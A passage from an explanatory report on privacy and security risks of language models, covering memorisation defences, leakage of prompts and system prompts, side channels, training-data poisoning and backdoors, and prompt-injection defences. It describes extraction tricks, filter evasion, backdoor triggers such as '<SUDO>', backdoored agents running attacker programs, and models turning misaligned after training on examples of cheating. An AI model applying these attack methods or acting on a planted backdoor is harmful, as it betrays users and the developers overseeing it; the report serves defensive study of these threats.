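Adding or removing one record can only slightly change the probability that training produces any particular kind of model. A smaller ε gives more privacy, and δ is a small allowance for cases outside the main bound. Developers usually achieve this guarantee by limiting how much each record can change the parameters at each step and adding random noise.

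The guarantee covers everything an attacker might do with the finished model, including repeated attempts. Suppose that a million attempts would have a 0.1% chance in total of making a model produce a patient's identity number that was not in its training data. With ε = 1, the same attack on a model trained on the patient's record would succeed with a probability of at most about 0.27% plus δ.

This protection applies to one record. If ten records contain the same secret, the multiplier can grow from e to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the guarantee offers little protection. Developers must also decide whether a "record" is a document or everything about one person, which is hard to determine in web text. The noise slows training and tends to make the model worse at rare material. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues still described the lost usefulness and extra computation as serious drawbacks. The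 method is therefore better suited to a model trained on a hospital's records, where each patient has one clearly defined record, than to one trained on the open web.

### Output filters and unlearning

An output filter compares the model's answer with a list of protected text and blocks matches. It uses fairly little compute and requires no retraining, but it protects only what is on the list, and a company may not want to keep a list of everyone's secrets. A filter that blocks only exact copies also misses copies with small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found that 2.57% of the Wikipedia passages tested could be extracted from OLMo 2 32B if near-exact copies counted, compared with 1.42% if only exact copies did. Some passages had no chance of appearing exactly but over an 85% chance of appearing with small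 differences.

Ahmed and colleagues got past some companies' filters by changing the maximum answer length. A company can also limit the number of requests or the length of prompts, which slows extraction but inconveniences legitimate users. None of these measures helps once the weights are public.

Unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular training data from a finished model. Deleting the data and retraining from scratch is certain to work, but it is far too expensive to do for every request. Cheaper methods adjust the existing parameters so that the model stops producing the text. These methods must avoid damaging the model's knowledge of related subjects, and the developer must first find every copy of the text, including paraphrases and quotations.

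It is also hard to verify that unlearning has worked. A model may still contain a passage that testers failed to extract, and may output it in response to another prompt. Fine-tuning can bring back text that post-training had hidden, and it may do the same for text that unlearning has suppressed. Wei and colleagues designed their models partly to test this, since they know exactly which biographies they inserted and how often. Until such tests show that unlearning reliably removes data, it is a reasonable way to reduce harm from a known leak, but weak evidence that someone's data is gone.

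### A novel, a password and a patient record

A model breaches confidentiality when it reproduces memorised text for someone who was not entitled to see it. Reproducing a published novel may infringe copyright, but it reveals nothing confidential. Reproducing the same text would be a breach if the model had learned it from an unpublished manuscript.

A password that someone has already leaked onto the web is a less clear-cut case. It was public before training began, but a model can spread it to people who would never have found the original page, and can keep it available after the page has gone. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 had memorised material that had since been removed from the internet. The owner can at least make the memorised copy useless by changing the password.

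Leaked medical records can do lasting harm because patients cannot change their medical history. If a hospital's records were in a model's training data, extracting one would be a breach, and membership inference alone could do harm. Learning that someone's record was used to train a model for an HIV clinic may reveal their diagnosis, even if the model never outputs any of the record. Morris and colleagues predict that most modern models are trained on too much data for reliable membership inference on an average record. This prediction gives little reassurance about unusual records, or about small models fine-tuned on one clinic's files.

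Public information can also cause harm when a model repeats it in the wrong setting. GPT-2 reproduced the name, address and phone number of a person who had published them as contact details for a software project. That person had not agreed to a chatbot giving them to people who asked about something else.

### Whether a model can hold personal data in law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and gives people rights to see, correct and erase it. If a model's weights count as personal data, those rights could apply to the model as well as to its training data, and publishing the weights could amount to disclosing personal data to everyone who downloads them.

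In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that LLMs do not store personal data because they hold only statistical relations between fragments of text. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, rejected such a general exemption in its Opinion 28/2024. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to get that data out of it, on purpose or by accident, using any means they are reasonably likely to try. Regulators have to decide this case by case. The opinion does not bind UK regulators.

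The experiments support the Board. Cooper and colleagues argued in their study of books that text a model can reproduce must be encoded somewhere in its parameters. The text is not in one identifiable place, and Hayes and colleagues write that models do not contain exact copies of their training data in the way a file does. But a compressed or encrypted file doesn't look like the original document either, and that doesn't make it anonymous.

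The Board's test is closer to a test of extraction than of memorisation. A phone number that the model outputs once in a hundred attempts is easy to extract, but one that would take longer than the age of the universe to produce is probably not extractable in practice, even if a statistical test can detect that the model memorised it. The result can also change for the same model if someone discovers a better attack.

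In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German court held that memorised text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy under copyright law, as can the text the model produces. The case was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues published in January 2026. The ruling does not settle the question for personal data, because copyright infringement depends on whether someone has copied a work, while data protection law depends on whether the information can be linked to a person.

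## Leakage of prompts, documents and conversations

An LLM application can also leak text that was never in the model's training data. A company's contracts, a patient's question to a chatbot and a developer's system prompt usually reach the model only when someone uses it. Leakage in use is the disclosure of such text to someone not entitled to see it. The text may be in the prompt, in a connected document store, in a log of past requests, or in the memory that some assistants keep between conversations.

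The remedy differs from that for memorised text because an administrator can find the secret. If a contract is in a connected store, she can delete it or change who may open it. Once the search index and any saved copies are up to date, the assistant can no longer retrieve it. Deleting the same contract from a training set would not change a model that had already learned from it. Differential privacy does not protect a contract in the prompt, because the model has to read the exact wording to answer questions about it.

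The two kinds of leak are connected when a provider trains new models on its customers' conversations. Customers who opt out of training keep their text out of future models, but the provider may still store it. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies that run models, has separate settings for training and storage (*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, 2026).

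Some leaks in use start with a hostile email or web page, as EchoLeak did, but many need neither.

### Confidential text sent to outside services

Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary worker at the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority, an Australian state agency, uploaded a spreadsheet of more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT. The spreadsheet included names, addresses and dates of birth of people connected to a housing programme, according to teiss' *Data breach exposes personal details of over 2,000*. The agency, which had not authorised the tool, put the number of people affected at 2,031 in its notice *Resilient Homes Program data breach*. In another notice, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, it said it had no evidence that anyone had made the data public but could not rule this out.

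This was a mishandling of data rather than a security failure in the strict sense, because nobody attacked the agency. Staff have long made the same mistake with personal email and online translation sites. Chatbots make it more tempting because they give better answers when staff paste in the whole document. Palmer (2026), in *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year*, reports a 93% rise in employees' attempts to upload sensitive data, though some of that may reflect wider use of AI at work.

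Once the text has left, its safety depends on companies the employee may never have heard of. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that researchers at the security company Dragos tested some of these companies by putting canary tokens, which are fake secrets that raise an alarm when someone uses them, in two million prompts. Each prompt contained a unique web link and keys to an empty account on Amazon's cloud, so any use of them showed which prompt someone had read.

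*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers had broken into three companies that run models for others, and that none of them knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, in late October 2026, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods and tried some of the keys planted in them within hours. Some of the requests stolen from the other two companies carried a "zero data retention" flag, which asks the provider not to store a prompt after answering it. The flag could not stop an intruder from copying prompts as they arrived, because a server needs readable text to run the model.

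Other leaks happened without a break-in. One marketplace sent each request to the seller with the lowest price, and sellers could turn on logging and keep the prompts. A Chinese AI laboratory's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of the prompts that Dragos had marked as not to be stored or collected.

OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, each one provider's access point for one model. It withdrew some of the labels as a precaution, and the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

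Dragos's study shows that such thefts happen, but not how often. It would have missed anyone who copied prompts without touching the bait. Every company between the user and the model can read the whole prompt and answer, so Dragos considers it safest to deal directly with the company that provides the service. Leaving passwords and keys out of prompts limits the damage if that company is itself breached.

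### System prompts

Developers often want to keep a system prompt private, but a user can try to obtain it by asking the model to repeat, translate or summarise the text that came before the conversation. If the developer has forbidden this, the request is a direct prompt injection. A filter that blocks exact copies of the system prompt would miss a translation.

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* links to several public collections of leaked system prompts, and to a leaked prompt from ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. Such texts need checking, because a model asked for its instructions may invent plausible ones. If it produces the same wording in separate conversations, the text is more likely to be genuine.

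OWASP advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. In one of its examples, the system prompt of a bank's chatbot contains a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. An attacker who learns this gains little if the bank's ordinary software enforces the limit. If the instruction is the only check, a customer might talk the model out of applying the limit without having read the prompt. In another example, the prompt contains credentials for a tool, and an attacker extracts them and uses them for other purposes. A developer can prevent this by keeping the credentials in the code that calls the tool, where the model can't read or repeat them.

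Hiding the system prompt still has some value, since its exact wording helps an attacker design an injection. But OWASP expects attackers to work out many of the rules anyway by watching how the model responds. Developers can test a system prompt by imagining it on a public website. If a stranger could use it to log in to something or get round a payment limit, the prompt contains a secret or a control that belongs elsewhere.

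Programmers made much the same mistake before LLMs, when they left passwords in the source code of web pages. But with an LLM, an attacker may get the hidden text just by asking for it in ordinary language.

### Retrieval and permissions

Suppose an employee asks her company's assistant, "How much does my manager earn?" The answer is in a spreadsheet that only the personnel department may open. Whether the assistant can read the spreadsheet depends on whose permissions its search uses.

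| | Search with the assistant's permissions | Search with the employee's permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Files the search can open | All company files, including the salary spreadsheet | Only files the employee could open herself |
| Text added to the prompt | The manager's row of the spreadsheet | The published pay scale |
| Likely answer | The manager earns £71,000 | The pay range for the manager's grade |
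| What protects the salary | At most, an instruction telling the model not to reveal it | A check by ordinary software before the model runs |

If the assistant retrieves files with its own permissions, it is a confused deputy, because it uses its access on behalf of an employee who lacks it. She need not be an attacker, and may have asked about a salary out of curiosity, without knowing that the answer came from a restricted file. The developer could tell the model to keep salaries private, but the model would then have to recognise every question that might reveal one. If the assistant uses the employee's permissions instead, the model never receives the salary, so it cannot disclose it however she words the question.

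OWASP therefore recommends that developers leave authorisation to software that applies fixed rules and keeps auditable records. The medical clerk in Zou and colleagues' contest instead relied on a rule in its system prompt, and direct attacks on confidential information in that contest sometimes succeeded.

Evidence from companies is less direct. IBM's 2025 survey, cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?*, found that 13% of organisations had reported AI-related breaches, and that 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. This fits OWASP's argument, but it does not show that the missing controls caused the breaches. Showing that would also require knowing how many organisations that reported no such breach lacked the same controls.

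Searching with the employee's permissions also has limits. If someone saved the salary spreadsheet in a folder open to all staff, the assistant will find it, even if no employee would have come across it by browsing. The software must also apply the permissions to copies. A personnel officer who asks the same question is entitled to the answer, but if the assistant saves it in a memory shared with other staff, the next person to ask may receive it too. If an employee asks in a group chat, everyone in the group must be entitled to the answer, as *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* argues.

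This is mostly a familiar failure of access control. A company's ordinary search engine also has to check who is asking. An LLM makes the failure harder to notice, because it can put a restricted figure into a fluent answer without showing the file it came from. It also makes it easier to infer restricted information from permitted information. An employee in a team of two who is allowed to see the team's total wage bill can subtract her own salary to get her colleague's, and an assistant could do this for her without opening any forbidden file.

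### Shared links, open storage and trackers

Many conversations leak through faults that any website could have. In October 2026 researchers at Parameter Labs showed that a person who opened a shared ChatGPT link could have all their private chats stolen. According to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026), the attacker created a public chat containing a chart. To draw it, ChatGPT's website loaded a mathematics library that accepted commands without checking them properly. This let the attacker run a program in the victim's logged-in browser session and send the chats to another server. This kind of attack, called cross-site scripting, does not involve deceiving the model. The researchers tested the flaw only on their own accounts and reported it on 18 October. OpenAI fixed it by 26 October and paid them $5,000.

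Users can expose a conversation by sharing it, even when the software has no such flaw. Anyone with the link can read the conversation, and search engines may find it. At least 200 shared conversations with Anthropic's Claude appeared in Google results, some containing CVs and health details, according to TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details, showed up*.

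Cybernews found 17.6 million files from the AI service 302.ai, including more than 144,000 chat logs, in storage left open to outsiders (Tech Times UK, *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files*, 2026). The files also included business documents (Abdullahi, *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, 2026). Nobody has confirmed that a malicious outsider took any of them.

Some chatbot websites send conversation data to outside companies through the tracking software they install. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) examined the web versions of 42 chatbots and found that 21 passed conversation titles to outside trackers. Nine passed on users' prompts word for word. Many also sent users' email addresses, which let the tracker connect a conversation to a person. The same kinds of trackers on shopping and news sites mostly record which pages someone viewed,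 whereas chatbot users may describe their symptoms or legal troubles in detail.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

Chatbots encrypt their traffic, but this does not hide the size and timing of each message. With the usual methods,

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where C is a constant. Most chatbots send an answer in pieces as the model produces it, so an eavesdropper can record a sequence of sizes and intervals. Information that escapes in this indirect way is called a side channel. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether the sequence gives away the topic of a conversation. The eavesdropper could be an internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network.

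The Microsoft researchers chose one topic, the legality of money laundering, and had an LLM write 100 versions of a question about it. They sent each version to 28 models 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the recorded traffic. They tested the classifiers on versions left out of the training data. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored over 97% on a measure that accounts for both missed conversations and false alarms.

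Real surveillance would be harder, because few people ask about any one topic. Suppose that there are 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the topic. If a classifier catches a share r of the relevant conversations and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the share of its alarms that are correct, called its precision, is

r / (r + 10,000 × f)

McDonald and Bar Or calculated that, for the same 17 models, an eavesdropper could catch 5% to 20% of the relevant conversations with 100% precision. That precision requires the false alarm rate f to be exactly zero, which a test of this size cannot establish. If the test included a fifth of the unrelated questions, or 2,343, a single false alarm would cut the precision at r = 50% from 100% to 10.5%, the figure they report for four of the models. They advise caution about these projections, and 100% is probably too high for real traffic.

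By November 2025, OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft and xAI had introduced protections, according to Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025). OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each piece of an answer. In a test on GPT-4o mini, this lowered the classifier's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, yet Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk with this protection in place. A high-scoring classifier can still be of little use to an eavesdropper because false alarms add up quickly when the topic is rare. In the main experiment, the classifier scored 93.4% on one model, but when it was set to catch a tenth of the relevant conversations, only 2.3% of those it flagged were relevant. Sending tokens in groups of five or more also removed most of the risk for most of the models tested.

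Whisper Leak reveals only the topic, but other side channels can reveal text. Weiss and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that an eavesdropper could work out the length of each token and often reconstruct the answer. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes researchers who extracted text from a confidential datastore at more than 25 tokens a second. Eavesdroppers have long used packet sizes to identify websites visited over encrypted connections. These attacks adapt that method to the way LLMs produce and send text, so they are among the most LLM-specific leaks that occur while a model is in use.

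### What self-hosting changes

An organisation that does not want to send its text to an AI company can run an open-weight model itself. *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government* (Lambert, 2025) describes how the UK's Department for Business and Trade did this. Staff wanted to analyse trade agreements, parliamentary debates and responses to public consultations, but the department feared that public tools might expose trade negotiations or personal data.

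The department runs the models on Amazon's SageMaker service, in a private network within its own data platform. The platform is cut off from the public internet, and only authorised users can access it. Lambert reports that the first trial, with fifteen participants, had no critical issues. This is an encouraging sign that the system works, but the trial did not test it against attackers.

Self-hosting in this sense can be done on rented computers. The department still relies on Amazon to keep its network private, but its prompts no longer go to a model company or through a chain of resellers. Outside trackers and eavesdroppers on public Wi-Fi also have much less opportunity to collect anything.

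Even inside the network, the department has to decide which documents each authorised user may see, because a search that ran with the model's permissions would still reveal salaries. The department is now also responsible for protecting any logs of prompts. Sharing hardware between teams, which Lambert recommends to save money, can create a side channel. Some systems reply faster by reusing work saved from similar earlier prompts. McDonald and Bar Or cite work by Zheng and colleagues in which one user of a shared system inferred other people's prompts from these differences in speed.

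Prompt injection also remains possible, because members of the public write the consultation responses and one of them could include instructions meant to distort the summary. The isolated network would make it hard to send data out but would not stop the model from following those instructions.

The main drawback of self-hosting is cost, which Lambert calls one of the biggest challenges because large models need expensive processors. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks that for most teams self-hosting makes sense only for their most sensitive work. Taiwan's government has also had separate rules for sensitive material since 2023. Its staff may not give confidential information to generative AI services, but they may use closed models on their own premises if the environment is confirmed to be secure, depending on how the material is classified.

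## Poisoned training data and tampered models

An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers still depends on whoever trained it, and on everyone whose text went into the training data. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in that data to change how the trained model behaves. The attacker often aims to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a rare phrase. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

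Poisoning happens earlier than prompt injection, and its effect lasts longer. Prompt injection, such as hiding instructions in an email, takes place while the assistant is in use, and its effect usually ends when the text leaves the prompt and any saved memory. An attacker who poisons training data acts before training finishes, perhaps months before anyone uses the model. Training stores the effect in the parameters, so every copy of the model has it in every conversation.

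### How attackers could reach the training data

Because much pre-training text comes from the public web, anyone who publishes a page may be writing training data, as Anthropic points out. An attacker doesn't even need a website. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted on someone else's page would end up in a training set. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and multiplied three rates:

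0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters for language and quality. About 0.13% of pages would therefore carry the attacker's text into the training data, a larger share than Wikipedia's in the dataset Graf and colleagues studied. They inserted the comments into archived copies rather than live websites, and they tested only one developer's filters.

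Since many products build on a few open-weight models, an attacker could also poison the data a company uses to adapt one, or publish a tampered model for others to download. People who download the model can examine its weights, but often not the data used to train it.

### The number of poisoned documents

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain share of the training data, so larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

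The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger `<SUDO>` and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

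They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when the tokens in a text are improbable:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ ln P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

If a model gave every token a probability of 1 in 50, its perplexity would be 50. Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised it by more than 200 at every model size, while the models still wrote coherent text without the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents. The backdoor also appeared after each model had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents, however much clean text came in between.

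The difference between a fixed count and a fixed share widens quickly as training data grows. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data. If an attacker had needed that share of every model's data, the number of poisoned documents required would have been as follows.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed at a fixed share | Documents that worked |
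|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 250 | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 833 | 250 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 2,917 | 250 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 5,417 | 250 |

If the number of poisoned documents needed for an attack grew in proportion to the training data, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would require 312,500. Nobody has shown that 250 would be enough at that scale.

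The success of other backdoors also depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues found this when they continued training a partly trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters, teaching it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely affected the attack. *SilentCall* (2026) reports that the success of backdoors in agents' tool use also depends on the number of poisoned examples.

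These results make poisoning look more practical, but they don't show that 250 poisoned documents are enough for a useful attack. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach a model, and it is easy to notice. Souly and colleagues measured it before any post-training, and further training on clean data slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor. Anthropic adds that the number of documents was never an attacker's main obstacle, because someone who could guarantee that one web page would be included in the training data could make that page longer.

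At Graf and colleagues' overall rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training data. Most of those pages have no comments, so an attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300, if the sites accepted the attacker's comments and a crawler later collected them. But the planted comments averaged under 40 words, far shorter than Souly and colleagues' documents, so 250 of them might not be enough.

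### Whether a backdoor survives post-training

A backdoor planted in pre-training is useful to an attacker only if it lasts until the product is released. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using agents that run commands on a computer. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set, then post-trained the models on clean data. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server when a trigger appeared. One trigger was a row of rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request.

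| Parameters | File path as trigger | Rare punctuation as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Each percentage is the share of prompts for which the agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. Unpoisoned models never produced it. The poisoned documents that worked best stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change. Documents that imitated a conversation with an agent reached only 3.2% with the file path on the largest model.

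Hu and colleagues' 0.1% is about 500,000 documents. When they cut this to 2,500, the punctuation trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Those 2,500 documents contained slightly more text than Souly and colleagues' 250, so it seems much harder to plant a harmful action in a finished agent than gibberish in a base model.

Other experiments suggest that post-training can remove much of the effect. Graf and colleagues poisoned models to favour one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the data raised this preference by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning. The smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points, so larger models lost more of the effect, the reverse of Hu and colleagues' result. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean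 training on human preferences switched off a backdoor planted during earlier fine-tuning, but Anthropic had earlier found backdoors that survived several kinds of safety training. A developer therefore can't be sure whether post-training will remove the effects of poisoning, and neither can an attacker who doesn't know the training recipe.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which a backdoor appeared only after they added clean data, which one might expect to dilute the poison or, at worst, make no difference.

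In their main experiment, they told a model to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists contained no German, but a model's outputs can carry statistical traces of its habits, which another copy of the same model picks up in training. A fresh copy fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the new model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone did not produce this effect.

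Clarke and colleagues explain it with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so training cannot tell which of them goes with German and mostly attributes it to the task. The clean examples contain the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. The model predicts that the fine-tuned copy will acquire this share of the trait:

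L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the two tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task or to the name. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task (q = 1) raises L to 76%, while adding unrelated data (q = 0) leaves it at 3%.

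The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating on tasks, under a system prompt that asked it to satisfy the grading script. When all the examples showed cheating, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned, meaning hostile or otherwise at odds with its developers' intentions. The rate was 15.7% when four-fifths of the examples were clean answers to similar tasks, and 6.0% when school maths problems replaced those clean answers. With the clean answers, the rate under an ordinary system prompt stayed near that of the model before fine-tuning.

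This is compatible with Souly and colleagues' finding that the amount of clean data hardly matters, because their poisoned documents displayed the unwanted behaviour openly and their training data always included plenty of ordinary text for comparison. Clarke and colleagues worked mostly with two small language models and fine-tuning data built for the purpose, so how often the effect occurs in real training is unknown. Even so, a company that tests a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone could wrongly conclude that the data is harmless.

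### Malicious code in model files

A downloaded model file can also contain ordinary malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes a model's weights from the code that runs them. An attacker can hide malicious code in a model file so that it runs as soon as someone loads the model, before anyone types a prompt. The code could steal passwords or install other software.

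Companies can use familiar methods to guard against malware in a model file. They can scan the file, load it on an isolated machine, or use a file format that stores only numbers. None of these would find a poisoned behaviour, because the poisoned weights are also only numbers, and a malware scanner cannot tell which of them encode a harmful response. Running the model on an isolated machine would still limit the damage if an agent with a backdoor tried to download something.

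### Records, signatures and filters

The UK government's Code of Practice also covers supply-chain security, which begins with knowing where a model and its data came from. A provenance record lists the sources of the data and the steps in training. If someone later finds poison in a dataset, the record shows which models were trained on it. For web text, a record can usually identify the page and the date of collection, but not the person who wrote a comment on that page.

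A digital signature lets a customer check that a model file is the one its publisher signed. Changing a single weight would make the check fail, so signing works well against someone who swaps or alters the file on its way to the customer. It doesn't protect against a publisher unknowingly training on poisoned data, because the publisher will then sign the poisoned model. *LLM Scalability Risk for Agentic-AI and Model Supply Chain Security* (Ahi, Agrawal and Valizadeh, 2026) proposes a "verifiable root of trust" that extends such cryptographic checks across a model's whole life. This would make tampering easier to trace and could confirm which data the developer used, but not that the data was safe.

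Filtering the data addresses poison more directly. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing successive copies of a page to find text added later. Some developers also have a model rewrite their training text. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish and other unnatural strings but kept about two-thirds of the planted false claims.

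If an attack needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents, a filter has to remove nearly all of them. An attacker who gets 5,000 documents into a collection still has 250 left after a filter removes 95%. Poison written as ordinary prose is also hard for a filter to recognise. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

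### Searching a finished model for backdoors

Microsoft has built a scanner that looks for backdoors in open-weight models without knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance. It relies partly on models memorising their poisoned training examples. When the researchers prompted a poisoned model with only the markers that normally frame a chat message, it often reproduced fragments of these examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects such fragments and tests which of them change the model's behaviour in suspicious ways, for example by making its output far less varied. Approximate triggers often work too, so the scanner doesn't need to find the exact wording.

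According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Microsoft says that the scanner works less well when the trigger leads to varied outputs, such as insecure code, which is probably closer to what a serious attacker would want. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so customers cannot use it on a model they reach only through a company's online service.

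In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with backdoors to test how well defenders can find triggers. They assumed that the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean version of the model. The most successful method tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases, but the researchers had put it on the list themselves. A defender has no such list when the trigger is a long phrase or a topic.

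More sophisticated searches found general-purpose jailbreaks but never the trigger, which shows that a phrase can make a model misbehave without having been planted. In one model, 344 other tokens ranked above the real trigger. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method they tested reliably finds every backdoor. A scan that finds a backdoor can justify rejecting the model, but a scan that finds none is weak evidence that the model is safe.

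### Evidence of poisoning outside experiments

The researchers planted the poison themselves in all of these experiments, and none of the studies reports a confirmed case of an outsider backdooring a commercial model through its training data. Some models with known backdoors exist for research. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, which switches from English to French after a Latin phrase that its developers deliberately included in pre-training.

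The lack of confirmed cases is only modest reassurance, since a backdoor can stay hidden until someone uses the trigger. But attackers also have easier options. To use a rare phrase as a trigger against an email assistant, an attacker would have to get poisoned text into the training data, wait for the model's release, hope that post-training had not removed the backdoor, and then send an email containing the phrase. Anyone who can send that email could instead put a malicious instruction in it today. Poisoning is more useful to an attacker when the model has become good at resisting injected instructions, or when the trigger is something victims type anyway, like Hu and colleagues' file paths.

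## Defences and what each can guarantee

Training, marking and filtering make the email assistant's model less likely to obey a stranger's instructions, while limits on tools and data reduce the harm if it obeys anyway. The first group of defences can only make attacks succeed less often, because nobody can make a model reliably separate instructions from data. Ordinary software can block a particular action however the attacker words the email, if programmers write the rule correctly and apply it everywhere.

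### Training and marking

In adversarial training, a developer adds attacks to the model's training data and rewards the model for ignoring them. OpenAI trains models to rank instructions in this way. Another method, SecAlign, gives the model two answers to a prompt that contains an injection, and trains it to prefer the one that does the user's task over the one that obeys the injection.

The newest models resist fixed attacks well. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attack cases against agents built on each of five models. They first tested the agents with no defence outside the model. Attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases with GPT-4.1 and 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and in none with GPT-5.5. The researchers caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might still work on GPT-5.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also had a low rate,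 2.1%, but it completed only 28% of ordinary tasks, so it may have lacked the skill to carry out the attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found in their contest that a model's robustness depended more on its family and training method than on its general capability.

A developer can also mark untrusted text. In one version of a technique called spotlighting, the application puts a special character between the words of every incoming email and tells the model never to follow instructions in marked text. In another technique, sandwiching, the application repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. David C writes that even putting outside content between XML tags can help. All of these depend on the model respecting the marks.

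Attackers can get past both training and marking by framing a request differently. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested such attacks on one model and measured how often an agent leaked a secret. The agent leaked it in 21.2% of cases with no defence, 38.8% when the application sent untrusted text in a separate channel, and 32.5% with SecAlign. The paper advises against ranking these three results, but they suggest that neither defence gave much protection. The rate was zero when a separate model with no access to the secret read the untrusted text.

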